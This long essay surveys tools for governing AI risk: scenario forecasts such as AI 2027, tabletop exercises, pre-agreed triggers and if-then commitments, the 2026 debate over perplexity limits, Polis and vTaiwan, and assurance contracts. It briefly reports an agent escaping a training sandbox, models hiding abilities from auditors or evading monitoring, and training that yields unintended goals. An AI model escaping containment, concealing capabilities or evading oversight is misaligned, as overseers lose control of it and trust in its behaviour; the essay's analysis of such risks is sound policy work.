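The blogger Steve Newman questioned the authors' estimate that AI would compress the research needed for superintelligence from about a hundred years to roughly one. He argued that a single bottleneck could prevent this. If 5% of the work can't go any faster, for example, that part will still take five years, however quickly AI does the rest.

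Ryan Greenblatt, who later helped write Plan A, answered that AI systems better than the best researchers at everything would leave no tasks that only people could do. He thought the more serious limit was the computing power needed for experiments. His reply addresses a shortage of human skill, but not how much more skilled researchers could achieve with the same computers.

Another critic, Peter Johnson, found that one of the authors' timeline models assumed progress would accelerate so strongly that it predicted AGI within a few years from almost any starting point. The authors admitted that they had built this part quickly and said they relied more on a second model. They have since given less weight to the measure used in the first model, the length of tasks AI can complete, partly because people disagree so much about how its growth will accelerate.

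Other critics objected to the form. Jessica Dai and Saffron Huang argued that AI 2027 makes disaster seem inevitable and obscures what people could do to prevent it. Inference Magazine's article, also titled *AI 2027*, recommends reading the scenario as both a forecast and speculative fiction. Kokotajlo and his co-authors offered to bet with sceptics, which at least gives them a financial stake in being right. One bet pays them $800 if AI 2027 is as accurate by April 2028 as Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario was, and costs them $100 if it isn't, so they need only an 11% chance of winning to break even.

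Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance read AI 2027, but nobody seems to have tied a particular government decision to the scenario. The Government Office for Science reports that British departments have used its scenarios widely to test policies. That is better evidence of use, but it doesn't identify a policy that changed as a result.

### Does scenario planning improve decisions?

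Few controlled studies have tested this, and most of those used students. In experiments that Paul Schoemaker published in 1993, business students who worked with scenarios gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities. That would help people who are overconfident, as the AI Digest's participants were about revenue, but it would make a student who was already well calibrated less so.

In 2013, Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf reported an experiment with about 250 management students. Those who went through a scenario planning process were less swayed by how a problem was worded and did better on the study's measure of decision quality. The students weren't running a real company, so the experiment can't show whether managers dealing with budgets and office politics would benefit too.

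In the research behind his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock found that working through detailed scenarios of a country's future often led specialists to give the possible outcomes probabilities that added up to well over 100%. Open-minded experts, who were usually the better forecasters, were especially prone to this because they could imagine each story so easily. Planners can avoid most of this error by requiring forecasters to divide exactly 100% among the scenarios and "none of these".

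Evidence about company results is weaker. René Rohrbeck and Menes Etingue Kum compared how well several dozen European multinationals were preparing in 2008 for the future with their results seven years later. The best-prepared companies were 33% more profitable than the average. But the researchers did not choose which companies planned carefully, so good management may explain both the planning and the profits. They also measured preparation in general, of which scenarios are only one part. Two earlier small studies, of British water companies and computing consultancies, compared companies that used scenario planning with others and found mixed results.

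An institution therefore has some reason to expect scenarios to loosen fixed assumptions, but little evidence that they will improve its results. On that basis, a half-day workshop is easy to justify, but a project on the scale of AI 2027 is harder unless many institutions will use it.

### A tabletop exercise from roles to debrief

In a written scenario, the writers decide how everyone behaves, while in a tabletop exercise the players decide. Suppose a government wants to know how it would respond if a developer's new model could break into almost any hospital network. It invites twelve people for half a day to play roles including the heads of two rival developers, officials from the American and Chinese governments, a health minister, a cybersecurity agency and a hospital manager. One person plays the AI systems, since these may act on their own.

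Every player receives the same summary of events, plus a private page with their own goals and secrets. One developer's board will dismiss its chief executive if the company loses its lead. The other developer has discovered that its model was stolen and has told nobody. The health minister knows only what has been in the news.

Each round represents three months. Players talk for 20 minutes, in public or in private, and then each gives the facilitator a written decision. The facilitator works out the results using rules set beforehand, and rolls dice for anything uncertain. For example, if an inspection has a 60% chance of finding a hidden training run, a roll of 1 to 6 on a ten-sided die means the inspection finds it. The facilitator then tells each player what they would know and introduces a new event, such as hospitals in one city losing access to their patient records.

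The game stops after four rounds, and the debrief should last at least 45 minutes. Players step out of their roles, reveal their private pages and explain what they misjudged. The facilitator asks whether each turning point came from a player's choice, a roll of the dice or a rule the designers had written. The group might discover that the health minister learned of the danger two rounds late because no law required the developer to tell anyone. A real official should then take responsibility for looking into that gap and reporting back by a set date.

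### What repeated games have found

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game in which teams act as governments and AI companies while the technology advances. In 2024 Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues published lessons from 43 games run over four years. In these games, races between the teams were destabilising, and cooperation between countries was crucial to avoiding catastrophe. Players often reached international agreements but struggled to make them robust. Cybersecurity was very important, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game.

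These lessons come from the recollections of the people who ran the games, which were not designed as experiments. They show which problems kept coming up, but not how often each would occur under different rules.

Governments have held exercises too. In spring 2025 Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted a full-day exercise on AI and national security with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank. Participants came from government, universities and business. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* presents the findings as preliminary and as a basis for more detailed planning.

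The American cybersecurity agency CISA ran two exercises on AI security incidents in 2024, the first with more than 50 experts and the second with about 150. It used them to develop a playbook, published in January 2025, on how companies and agencies can voluntarily share information about attacks on AI systems. The link between exercise and practical change is fairly clear here, perhaps because many participants belonged to the organisations that would have to respond.

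### How much to trust a game

A handful of games provides very little information about probabilities. If two out of six end in a treaty, the best estimate is that a third of such games would, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 4% to 78%. Even with 43 games, the margin of error would be about 15 percentage points either way for an outcome that happened in half of them. These intervals only describe how often the outcome would occur in more games with the same rules and similar players.

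The designers' assumptions can also determine the result. If the rules make accidents more likely whenever teams race, players will keep finding that racing is dangerous. Organisers can check for this by changing one important rule between games, such as the chance that an inspection finds cheating. If treaties collapse when that chance is 30% but survive when it is 60%, inspection matters, and the next step is to find out how often real inspectors would find cheating.

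Players won't lose an election or a company if they choose badly, so they may take risks that a real president would avoid, or sign a treaty because they like the people across the table. Inviting real officials adds knowledge of laws and procedures but doesn't recreate the pressure of a real decision. If foreign or commercial rivals are in the room, officials may also hide what they would really do.

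A game is much better evidence of gaps in institutions' plans. If a single run shows that two agencies each expect the other to shut down a stolen model, the organisers don't need more runs to confirm the problem. They can check the law to find out who has the power to do it.

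## Agreeing beforehand what will trigger action

Officials can spend months arguing about whether it is time to act, even after a forecast or an exercise has shown that a danger is coming. A trigger lets them have that argument in advance. They choose a level of some measurement or forecast and agree on what they will do when it reaches that level.

### Cash before the flood

Aid agencies have used triggers since the mid-2010s in a practice called forecast-based financing. A fund sets money aside and releases it when the forecast probability of a flood, drought or storm passes an agreed level, whereas donors usually pay for relief after a disaster.

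In 2020 the United Nations' emergency fund and its World Food Programme agreed beforehand which forecasts would trigger flood aid along the Jamuna river in Bangladesh. The trigger had two stages. Agencies would prepare if a global flood model showed, ten days ahead, more than a 50% chance of a one-in-five-year flood. They would pay out if Bangladesh's forecasters then predicted, five days ahead, that the water would rise 85 centimetres above the official danger level. The forecasts met both conditions in July, and the World Food Programme sent 23,434 households 4,500 taka each, about $53, shortly before the flood peaked.

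Ashley Pople, Ruth Hill and colleagues evaluated the payments in *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* (2021). Households that received the money were 36% less likely to go a day without eating during the flood than similar households that didn't get it, and they were still eating better three months later. The agencies didn't choose recipients at random, so other differences between the households may explain part of the gap.

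One flood can't show how often the trigger gives false alarms. When a calibrated forecast gives exactly a 50% chance of a flood, no flood follows half the time, although the second stage should screen out some of those errors. The payout was about $1.2 million, or $53 per household. If half of all payouts were false alarms, the fund would spend about $2.5 million, or $106 per household, for each flood it caught. Not all of the extra money would be wasted, because a poor family can use $53 whether or not its house floods.

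Other precautions are worth much less if the flood never comes. For a Red Cross project in Uganda, Erin Coughlan de Perez and colleagues asked how often disaster managers would accept taking each type of action in vain, then set the forecast probability that would trigger it to match. This is a practical version of the cost-loss rule.

The Bangladesh plan specified everything a trigger needs: an indicator (the river forecast), the level that would prompt action, the action itself, who would decide, who would pay, and how the partners could revise the terms between floods. When the water rose, the partners didn't have to call a meeting or look for a donor.

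### How early is early enough?

A river takes days to rise, but some precautions against AI take much longer. Suppose the health ministry needs 12 months to protect its hospitals. Its officials think the hospitals will be in danger once AI models can complete hacking tasks that take a skilled person 80 hours. If that length doubles every four months, it will double three times while the ministry prepares. The ministry therefore has to start when models reach 10 hours, an eighth of the dangerous level. In general,

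trigger level = dangerous level / 2^(*L*/*D*),

where *L* is the time that preparation takes and *D* is the doubling time. The table shows what happens if the ministry sets its trigger at 10 hours and the doubling time turns out to be something other than four months.

| True doubling time | Time from 10 hours to 80 | Protection is ready | Trigger that would have been right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 6 months | 6 months late | 1.25 hours |
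| 3 months | 9 months | 3 months late | 5 hours |
| 4 months | 12 months | on time | 10 hours |
| 5 months | 15 months | 3 months early | 15 hours |
| 7 months | 21 months | 9 months early | 24 hours |

The ministry should plan for a doubling time somewhat shorter than its best estimate, because preparing three months early only costs some money, while preparing three months late leaves the hospitals exposed. It should also include in *L* the time before preparation starts. If testers take two months to publish a result and officials take two more to sign a contract, *L* is 16 months and the trigger falls to 5 hours.

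The present level of AI capability can be harder to measure than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's estimates of the length of tasks that models can complete, allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, which would change the ministry's 12 months of notice by about one month. But a systematic error in the human times could make the lengths themselves 2.3 times too long or too short, which is equivalent to nearly five months of progress at a four-month doubling time. The error cancels out if the ministry used the same tests to set its dangerous level of 80 hours, but not if it took that figure from, say, a study of real break-ins.

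Trends can also change after an institution sets its trigger. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index of AI capabilities began to grow 90% faster in April 2024, and that METR's task lengths began to grow 40% faster that October. If growth sped up by 90% on the day models reached 10-hour tasks, the ministry would have just over six months instead of twelve.

A trigger based on a forecast can adjust to such changes. The ministry could agree to start work when its forecasters see more than a 10% chance that models will pass 80 hours within a year, an estimate they would raise as soon as they saw progress speeding up. But forecasters have tended to underestimate AI progress, and officials can influence a panel's forecast more easily than a test score. If the ministry can tolerate more false alarms, it could use both triggers and act on whichever comes first.

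### If-then commitments

In AI safety, triggers usually take the form of if-then commitments. Holden Karnofsky gives an example in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). If a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer must make sure that customers can't easily get such help from it. If the developer doesn't have the safeguards ready, it must delay releasing the model or even stop developing it.

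Anthropic published the first company policy of this kind in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That month, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish the levels of risk they would consider intolerable.

These policies mostly avoid forecasting dates by requiring frequent tests. Anthropic at first committed to testing its models whenever their effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms, had grown fourfold. Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase. This works if a company can put safeguards in place before the next test. If better security takes a year to build, the company has to foresee the need a year ahead.

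Both Anthropic and OpenAI loosely recognised this. OpenAI promised in its first framework to forecast how risks would develop, to give itself lead time for safety and security work. In October 2024 Anthropic began asking its staff for informal forecasts of whether test results would improve before the next full round of testing. A forecast alone did not oblige either company to act.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, goes further. Companies can choose to sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories that develop the most capable models define tiers of risk, then estimate when they will have a model beyond the highest tier they have already reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can draw on surveys and other people's forecasts, but must explain their assumptions. That gives regulators much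 of what they need to calculate lead times. But the code doesn't set a probability at which a company must start preparing, or require anyone to score the estimates afterwards.

Regulators have also used the amount of computing power used in training as an indicator, because they can measure it before anyone knows what a model can do. Under the AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose a systemic risk. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that such laws assume AI becomes more capable through more pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text from a huge collection of it. At the time, however, companies were turning to models that reason at length before answering.

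### A limit measured in perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed measuring the results of pretraining instead of the computing power that goes into it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, recommended in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. He thinks most AI methods make use of intelligence that comes from learning to predict.

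Suppose a model gives the next three words in a document probabilities of 50%, 25% and 12.5%. Their geometric mean is 25%, and perplexity is 1 divided by that, or 4. On average the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which they also call pretraining loss.

Pachocki suggested that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. On 30 November OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, backed the idea in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They said the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But as Constantin points out, they did not say where to set the limit, who would check that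 developers respect it or what would happen to one that didn't.

Pachocki also published the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on some of the company's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the 13 models for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* and found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. If developers set a limit 0.1 below the present level, they would reach it in four and a half years at the old rate but in less than eight months at the new one.

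Nobody knows which rate of progress to plan for. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once. If so, the fast rate comes from catching up and should slow. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is partly an artefact of measurement.

Broader measures of what AI can do did not show the same break. On 5 December, METR's researchers suggested a tentative explanation, that models may differ in how well they use longer answers, as reported in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Until researchers know why the indicators disagree, when a developer reaches a limit will depend heavily on which indicator the limit uses.

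### What perplexity leaves out

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed OpenAI's data and published Anthropic's own, but found three problems with using loss as a limit.

The first is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which models practise tasks and receive rewards. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, yet they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3, as 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026) explains.

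Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could easily avoid the limit by making the loss look worse without weakening the model. The third is that a limit would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models with unintended goals. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for this training, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

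OpenAI's figures support the first objection. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that perplexity barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although GPT-5.2 was far more capable. A limit just below GPT-4's perplexity would hardly have slowed OpenAI in those years.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, used models that anyone can download to estimate how much progress would continue under a limit. Among those with equal perplexity, capabilities improved 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier, with a 95% range of 35% to 75%. If the same were true of the leading companies, a year's progress would take about 23 months under a limit. Ivanov doubts that the result would apply directly to them, partly because companies that could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into everything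 else.

Comparing companies is also hard, because each measures loss on its own data and in its own units. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that Kaplan thinks only the shapes of the two companies' curves can be compared. This problem seems easier to fix. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think an independent body could readily build a common set of test documents.

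Larsen and colleagues of the AI Futures Project nevertheless support a limit if a reasonable third party adjudicates it. They think a flawed standard would still slow development, and that developers could amend it as they found the flaws. That is a fair reply to the objection that perplexity is incomplete. The objection about reinforcement learning is more serious because, if it is right, the limit could make the remaining progress more dangerous. Kaplan proposes tracking loss alongside the capabilities of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. A limit on all four would be harder to get around, but it would give developers more to dispute.

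### Limiting research as well as models

A limit on new models also leaves companies free to keep finding better training methods. Larsen and colleagues call this unused progress an overhang. If the parties relax the agreement or a company breaks it, companies no longer following the limit can apply everything they have learned and quickly return to something close to the original trend. A rival that steals the methods can use them immediately.

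The AI Futures Project would prefer to cap the computing power that companies spend on AI research and development. The cap slows the discovery of new methods, and inspectors can count computers without judging how dangerous a model is. It also creates an overhang, since a company could later move its computers back to research. The group wants the cap now, whatever the tests show, because it thinks alignment, security and society's preparations are already inadequate. A trigger is most useful to people who think the dangerous level of capability is still some way off.

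In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a general pause as neither feasible nor desirable and proposes a law with several parts. One part would make a company that develops a significantly more capable model wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. The table compares Amodei's and OpenAI's proposals with the Bangladesh plan.

| | Flood payments in Bangladesh | OpenAI's limits | Amodei's waiting period |
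|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | river forecasts | perplexity and other measurements | capabilities of a new model |
| Level | 50% chance of a large flood, then a forecast 85 cm above danger level | not stated | "significantly greater" than before |
| Action | send cash | train no further until monitoring improves | keep the model out of AI research for 60–90 days |
| Who decides | the forecasts, under rules fixed beforehand | not stated | a government agency, at least on extensions |
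| Who pays | a UN fund | developers, in lost progress | developers, in lost progress |
| Revision | partners, between floods | limits loosen as safety improves | the agency can lengthen the wait |

Both AI proposals are first outlines, so the gaps are unsurprising. But the phrase "significantly greater" could cause the same trouble as "serious attack" did in the hospital question. A company whose rival is two months behind has a strong reason to call its new model a modest improvement.

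### Six weeks of delay, two or three days gained

Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, without needing an agreement to do so. According to the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. No incident prompted the decision.

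*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that delaying Anthropic's training run by six weeks postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or at most about 7% of the delay. The group thinks its model slightly understates the effect. Anthropic continued its research during the delay, so it can start the run in January with better methods than it had in November.

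In the same model, shorter but repeated waits cause longer delays. Anthropic also committed, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. If it kept doing this as AI took over more of the work, the full automation of AI research would be delayed by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A 60-to-90-day wait from January 2027, applied to every improvement in a model, would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These are medians of very wide distributions, from a group that wants a much longer slowdown, so the ranking of the measures is more believable than the exact delays.

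Competition also limits how much a developer can achieve by delaying alone. If it is two months ahead of its nearest rival, a plausible lead given the gaps that Amodei described, and delays for three, the rival reaches the dangerous level first. The world gains two months at most, and the third month adds nothing except the loss of the developer's lead. OpenAI met the same problem in September, when it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a training sandbox, a test environment meant to be sealed. It said the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

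Acting alone can still be worthwhile. Anthropic can make its own model safer and harder to steal in six weeks even if the frontier hardly slows, and Lifland values the 14-day wait partly as practice. Acting alone also gives rivals some evidence that Anthropic will accept a disadvantage, which matters in a stag hunt. To gain months of delay, though, a developer needs its rivals to slow down too.

### How triggers fail

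Companies can game an indicator. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It would assign zero probability to any text containing one, so its perplexity would be infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might struggle with subtler ones, such as a change in how the model divides text into pieces. To catch those, they would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out abilities the company had hidden.

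Acting when either of two indicators passes its level makes gaming harder but causes more false alarms. If each indicator misses 20% of dangerous models and gives a false alarm for 10% of safe ones, using both this way cuts the misses to 4% and raises the false alarms to 19%. These figures assume the errors are independent, which they won't be if the company is manipulating both indicators.

A company can also redefine the level or the action when the time comes to act. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its stricter security standard to exclude some threats from insiders, shortly before releasing the first model to which it applied that standard. The change may have been reasonable, but Anthropic was rewriting a standard that it had to meet itself. One remedy is to let revisions apply only to models whose training hasn't started, as the flood partners revise their plan between floods. Another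 is to give an outside body the final say on any change that loosens the rules.

A trigger may also not be binding. OpenAI has said since April 2025 that it may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its earlier commitment to pause whenever its own safeguards fell behind, arguing that the world could become less safe if careful developers stopped while others carried on. Both companies were responding to a real problem, and pledges that take effect only if others sign are meant to solve it. But a trigger that can be relaxed because of what rivals do is weakest when competition is fiercest, which is when it is most needed.

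Setting money aside can make a promise harder to abandon. The flood fund had its $53 payments ready before the forecast came. A health ministry could likewise sign a contract now to pay for hospital protection once an independent tester reports that models have reached 10 hours. Officials who later changed their minds would have to break the contract openly, which is much harder than letting a promise lapse.

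## Tools for reaching a joint decision

Suppose five AI developers accept the same forecast, a 25% chance that models released next year will let criminals shut down hospitals. They may still disagree about what to do. Some may care more about the medical research that delaying the release would hold up. Others may want a delay but refuse to go first, or doubt that rivals who promise to wait will do it. More accurate forecasts won't settle these disagreements. Facilitation tools can help people with different priorities find a proposal they all accept. Conditional pledges protect whoever signs first, and inspection lets the parties check on each other.

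### Polis and the search for common ground

Polis is free software for consulting large numbers of people online. Suppose a health ministry uses it to ask staff, patients and taxpayers how hospitals should prepare for cyberattacks. Officials begin with a few short statements, such as "Every ward should keep paper copies of its patients' medication lists." Participants see one statement at a time and choose agree, disagree or pass. They can also add statements for others to vote on, but they can't reply to anyone, which limits trolling.

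Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues describe in *Polis* (2021) how the software processes votes. It makes a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement, and records agreement as 1, disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. Few people vote on every statement, so it fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. It leaves out anyone who has voted fewer than seven times. It then reduces the table to a two-dimensional map that places people who vote alike close together, and sorts them into two to five groups.

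Finally, Polis ranks the statements by their support across groups. For each group, it estimates the chance that a member agrees with a statement as

(1 + number who agree) / (2 + number who voted),

and multiplies the results for all the groups together. In this example, everyone has voted on both statements.

| Statement | Group of 80 | Group of 20 | Overall support | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
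| Ban outside software suppliers | 72 agree | 2 agree | 74% | 0.12 |
| Keep paper medication lists | 56 agree | 14 agree | 70% | 0.47 |

A simple count would rank the ban first, although one group almost unanimously rejects it. Polis ranks the paper lists first. But the group of 20 has as much influence on the score as the group of 80, so the ranking depends heavily on how the software divides people into groups.

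In *It Takes Three to Converse*, Gelauff (2026) examined 119 Polis conversations and found that the software's division of participants into groups is less reliable than it looks. Polis looks for at least two groups even when participants broadly agree, and it reported exactly two in about three quarters of the conversations. It also starts from its previous grouping each time new votes arrive. When Gelauff instead grouped the final votes from scratch, the number of groups changed in 42 of the 112 conversations he could compare.

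Polis also tends to show people statements that others like. Of two otherwise similar statements with ten votes each, one that everybody supports is 121 times as likely to be shown next as one that everybody rejects. In a typical conversation, 332 people cast about 33 votes each on a list of 128 statements, so most people never saw most of the statements. Gelauff recommends that organisers download the votes afterwards and do their own analysis. He also cites a 2024 randomised trial in which people felt better represented by another algorithm's summary than by Polis's.

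### What happened in Taiwan

In 2014, Taiwanese protesters occupied government buildings over a trade deal with China. The government then invited activists to build a better way to consult the public. In 2015, volunteer programmers launched vTaiwan, which combined Polis with face-to-face meetings.

An early test was how to regulate Uber. According to MIT Technology Review's *The simple but ingenious system Taiwan uses to crowdsource its laws* (2018), voters soon split into two groups, with Uber's opponents outnumbering its supporters by about two to one. Both groups then tried to win votes from the other side by posting statements about issues such as passenger safety and insurance. Seven statements won almost universal approval, including one that private passenger vehicles should be registered. Audrey Tang, who later became digital minister, took them into talks with Uber, taxi drivers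 and experts, and the government adopted rules along similar lines. *Sorting a Public?*, a later analysis of the same debate, found signs of more nuanced positions than the two groups suggested.

According to vTaiwan's website, people had used it in 26 cases by August 2018, and 80% of them had led to "decisive government action". Plurality's *The Life of a Digital Democracy* gives a later total of 28 issues, with 80% leading to legislative action. These figures are weak evidence of how often vTaiwan changed the government's mind, because the government used it mainly for questions about the digital economy, where officials may already have wanted new rules.

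Government action could also fail. In 2016 about 450 people helped break a deadlock over online alcohol sales, and within weeks the government had put their recommendations into a draft bill. A new president then took office and withdrew all pending bills, and this one never became law. The Uber settlement lasted longer but was also challenged. AmCham Taiwan's *Uber Stays in Taiwan, But at a Price* (2020) reports that in 2019, under pressure from the taxi industry, the transport ministry introduced a clause that allowed Uber to operate only by working with taxi companies.

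No law required the government to follow vTaiwan's recommendations. Jason Hsu, a former legislator who helped create the platform, called it "a tiger without teeth". Noveck's *Was vTaiwan such a big flop, after all?* quotes him as saying that the government had not used it for any major decision since 2018. vTaiwan had about 200,000 users at its peak. In 2025, according to People Powered's *vTaiwan's hybrid approach to digital deliberation with AI*, it had five to seven active volunteers, about 50 people at each event and no direct government support.

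The government's own petition site, Join, also uses Polis and attracted many more people, nearly five million by 2018. When a petition passes 5,000 signatures, a participating agency has to answer it point by point. The agency can still say no, but it has to explain why.

### An AI that drafts the group's statement

Polis can only rank statements that people have written. In 2023, researchers led by Google DeepMind tested an AI system that writes new ones. They named it the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who proposed that reasonable people would agree if they debated under ideal conditions.

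*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes a procedure in which about five people each write a private paragraph on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and a second predicts how each participant would rank them. The system uses these predicted rankings in a simulated election to choose which drafts to show. Participants then rank those drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner. The system uses the criticisms to produce revised statements, and the group votes again. The process takes about 15 minutes.

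The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. In one of them, 75 groups compared the machine's statements with those of a human mediator, a randomly chosen participant whom the researchers had trained and promised a bonus for winning. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The human mediators were not professionals and could not revise their statements after hearing criticism, so the machine only modestly outperformed a weak baseline.

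People's own opinions also moved closer together. In the first main set of groups, the share in which everyone took the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. A separate set of participants who only read and rated each other's opinions did not converge, so the mediation seems to have caused the change. The mediator may not have to be an AI, since opinions converged about as much in rounds where the group preferred the human mediator's statement.

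The machine's statements reflected minority opinions as well as majority ones. People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had about 29% of the influence on the first statements and 36% on the revised ones. Outside readers found the machine's statements clearer than the human mediators', but no better at including the minority view.

Critics object to agreement as a goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that Habermas himself did not think debate should aim at consensus. It also cites Palomo Hernández, who points out that whoever chooses the system's training data and target decides what deliberation is for. Tessler and colleagues reply that people can endorse a statement because it describes their disagreement fairly. That is true, but a system designed to win endorsement can also succeed by leaving out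 whatever divides the group. Hospital managers and finance officials could all endorse "protect patients at a reasonable cost" without agreeing on who will pay the 10 million.

The system also doesn't check facts, so a misinformed group may get a well-written but misinformed statement. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would facilitate it, especially if they were sceptical of AI. That could badly distort a consultation about AI policy, because the people most worried about the technology would be the most likely to stay away.

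### Asking the public about AI

Some AI companies have used these methods to consult the public about their own products. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to help choose rules for a chatbot. Participants used Polis to vote on existing rules or add their own (Anthropic, *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, 2023). For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth and colleagues trained one model on the public's rules and another on Anthropic's. The two performed equally well on ordinary tasks, and the model trained on the public's rules showed less bias across nine social categories.

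Anthropic nevertheless kept its own rules for its products. When it released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights. Anthropic (2026) later surveyed a much larger group, nearly 52,000 Americans, about their hopes and fears for AI and found that 64% feared job losses. A survey like this can show a company what worries people, but respondents don't have to look for rules they could all accept.

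OpenAI paid for similar experiments in 2023. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023) describes one in which members of the public were asked how AI assistants should handle sensitive subjects such as medical advice. Software identified answers that had support across different groups, and GPT-4 turned them into draft policy clauses. Experts and the public revised the draft before a final vote. In August 2025 OpenAI changed some of its written rules for model behaviour after a separate survey of about 1,000 people in several countries.

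In December 2024 vTaiwan held an event on AI governance and later presented the results to Taiwan's human rights commission. One of its organisers says that the commission's recommendations on a draft AI law reflect some of those results. The volunteers also learned to check AI's work on their consultations. When they used AI to remove offensive wording from comments at an event about fraud, it replaced a slang word that can mean either a driver or someone who collects money for fraudsters with "basic labor of the fraud gangsters".

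In each case the sponsor or the authorities decided afterwards which results to use. A company could give participants more influence by promising beforehand either to adopt any rule that, for example, at least 70% of every group supports, or to publish its reasons for refusing. Without such a promise, a company can learn from a consultation what the public wants and be no more likely to act on it.

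### Pledges that bind only if others sign

Companies may also agree on what they should do and still not do it, because each would bear the loss from its own action while everyone shared the benefit. Suppose each of five firms can delay its next model. A firm loses 3 by delaying, and every firm gains 1 for each firm that delays, including itself. Each firm ends up 2 better off if all five delay, but a firm that delays alone ends up 2 worse off. Whatever the others do, a firm does 2 better by not delaying, because its own delay loses it 3 and gains it only 1. This is the prisoner's dilemma from the earlier two-developer example, with more players.

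An assurance contract is a pledge that binds its signers only if enough others sign. The table shows a firm's payoff under two possible thresholds.

| Other firms that sign | Five must sign: payoff if it signs | Five must sign: payoff if it stays out | Four must sign: payoff if it signs | Four must sign: payoff if it stays out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
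| 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

If an agreement to delay takes effect only when all five firms sign, signing is never worse for a firm than staying out, and it is better when the other four have signed. No firm can benefit from the others' delay without joining in, because there will be no delay unless it signs.

If only four have to sign, the firm that stays out gains 4 while each signer gains 1. Every firm would therefore like to be the one that stays out, and they may all hold back, hoping the others will sign. If each firm signs with a probability of two thirds, no firm can do better by changing its own probability, but the pledge gets enough signatures only 46% of the time.

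Requiring every signature also has a drawback, because it gives each firm a veto. Suppose delaying would cost one of the five firms 6 instead of 3. That firm would lose 1 even if everyone delayed, so it would refuse to sign and the pledge would fail. The other four each stand to gain 2, so they could still get it to sign by paying it a combined total of slightly more than 1. But then a firm that would have signed anyway has a reason to claim that its costs are high.

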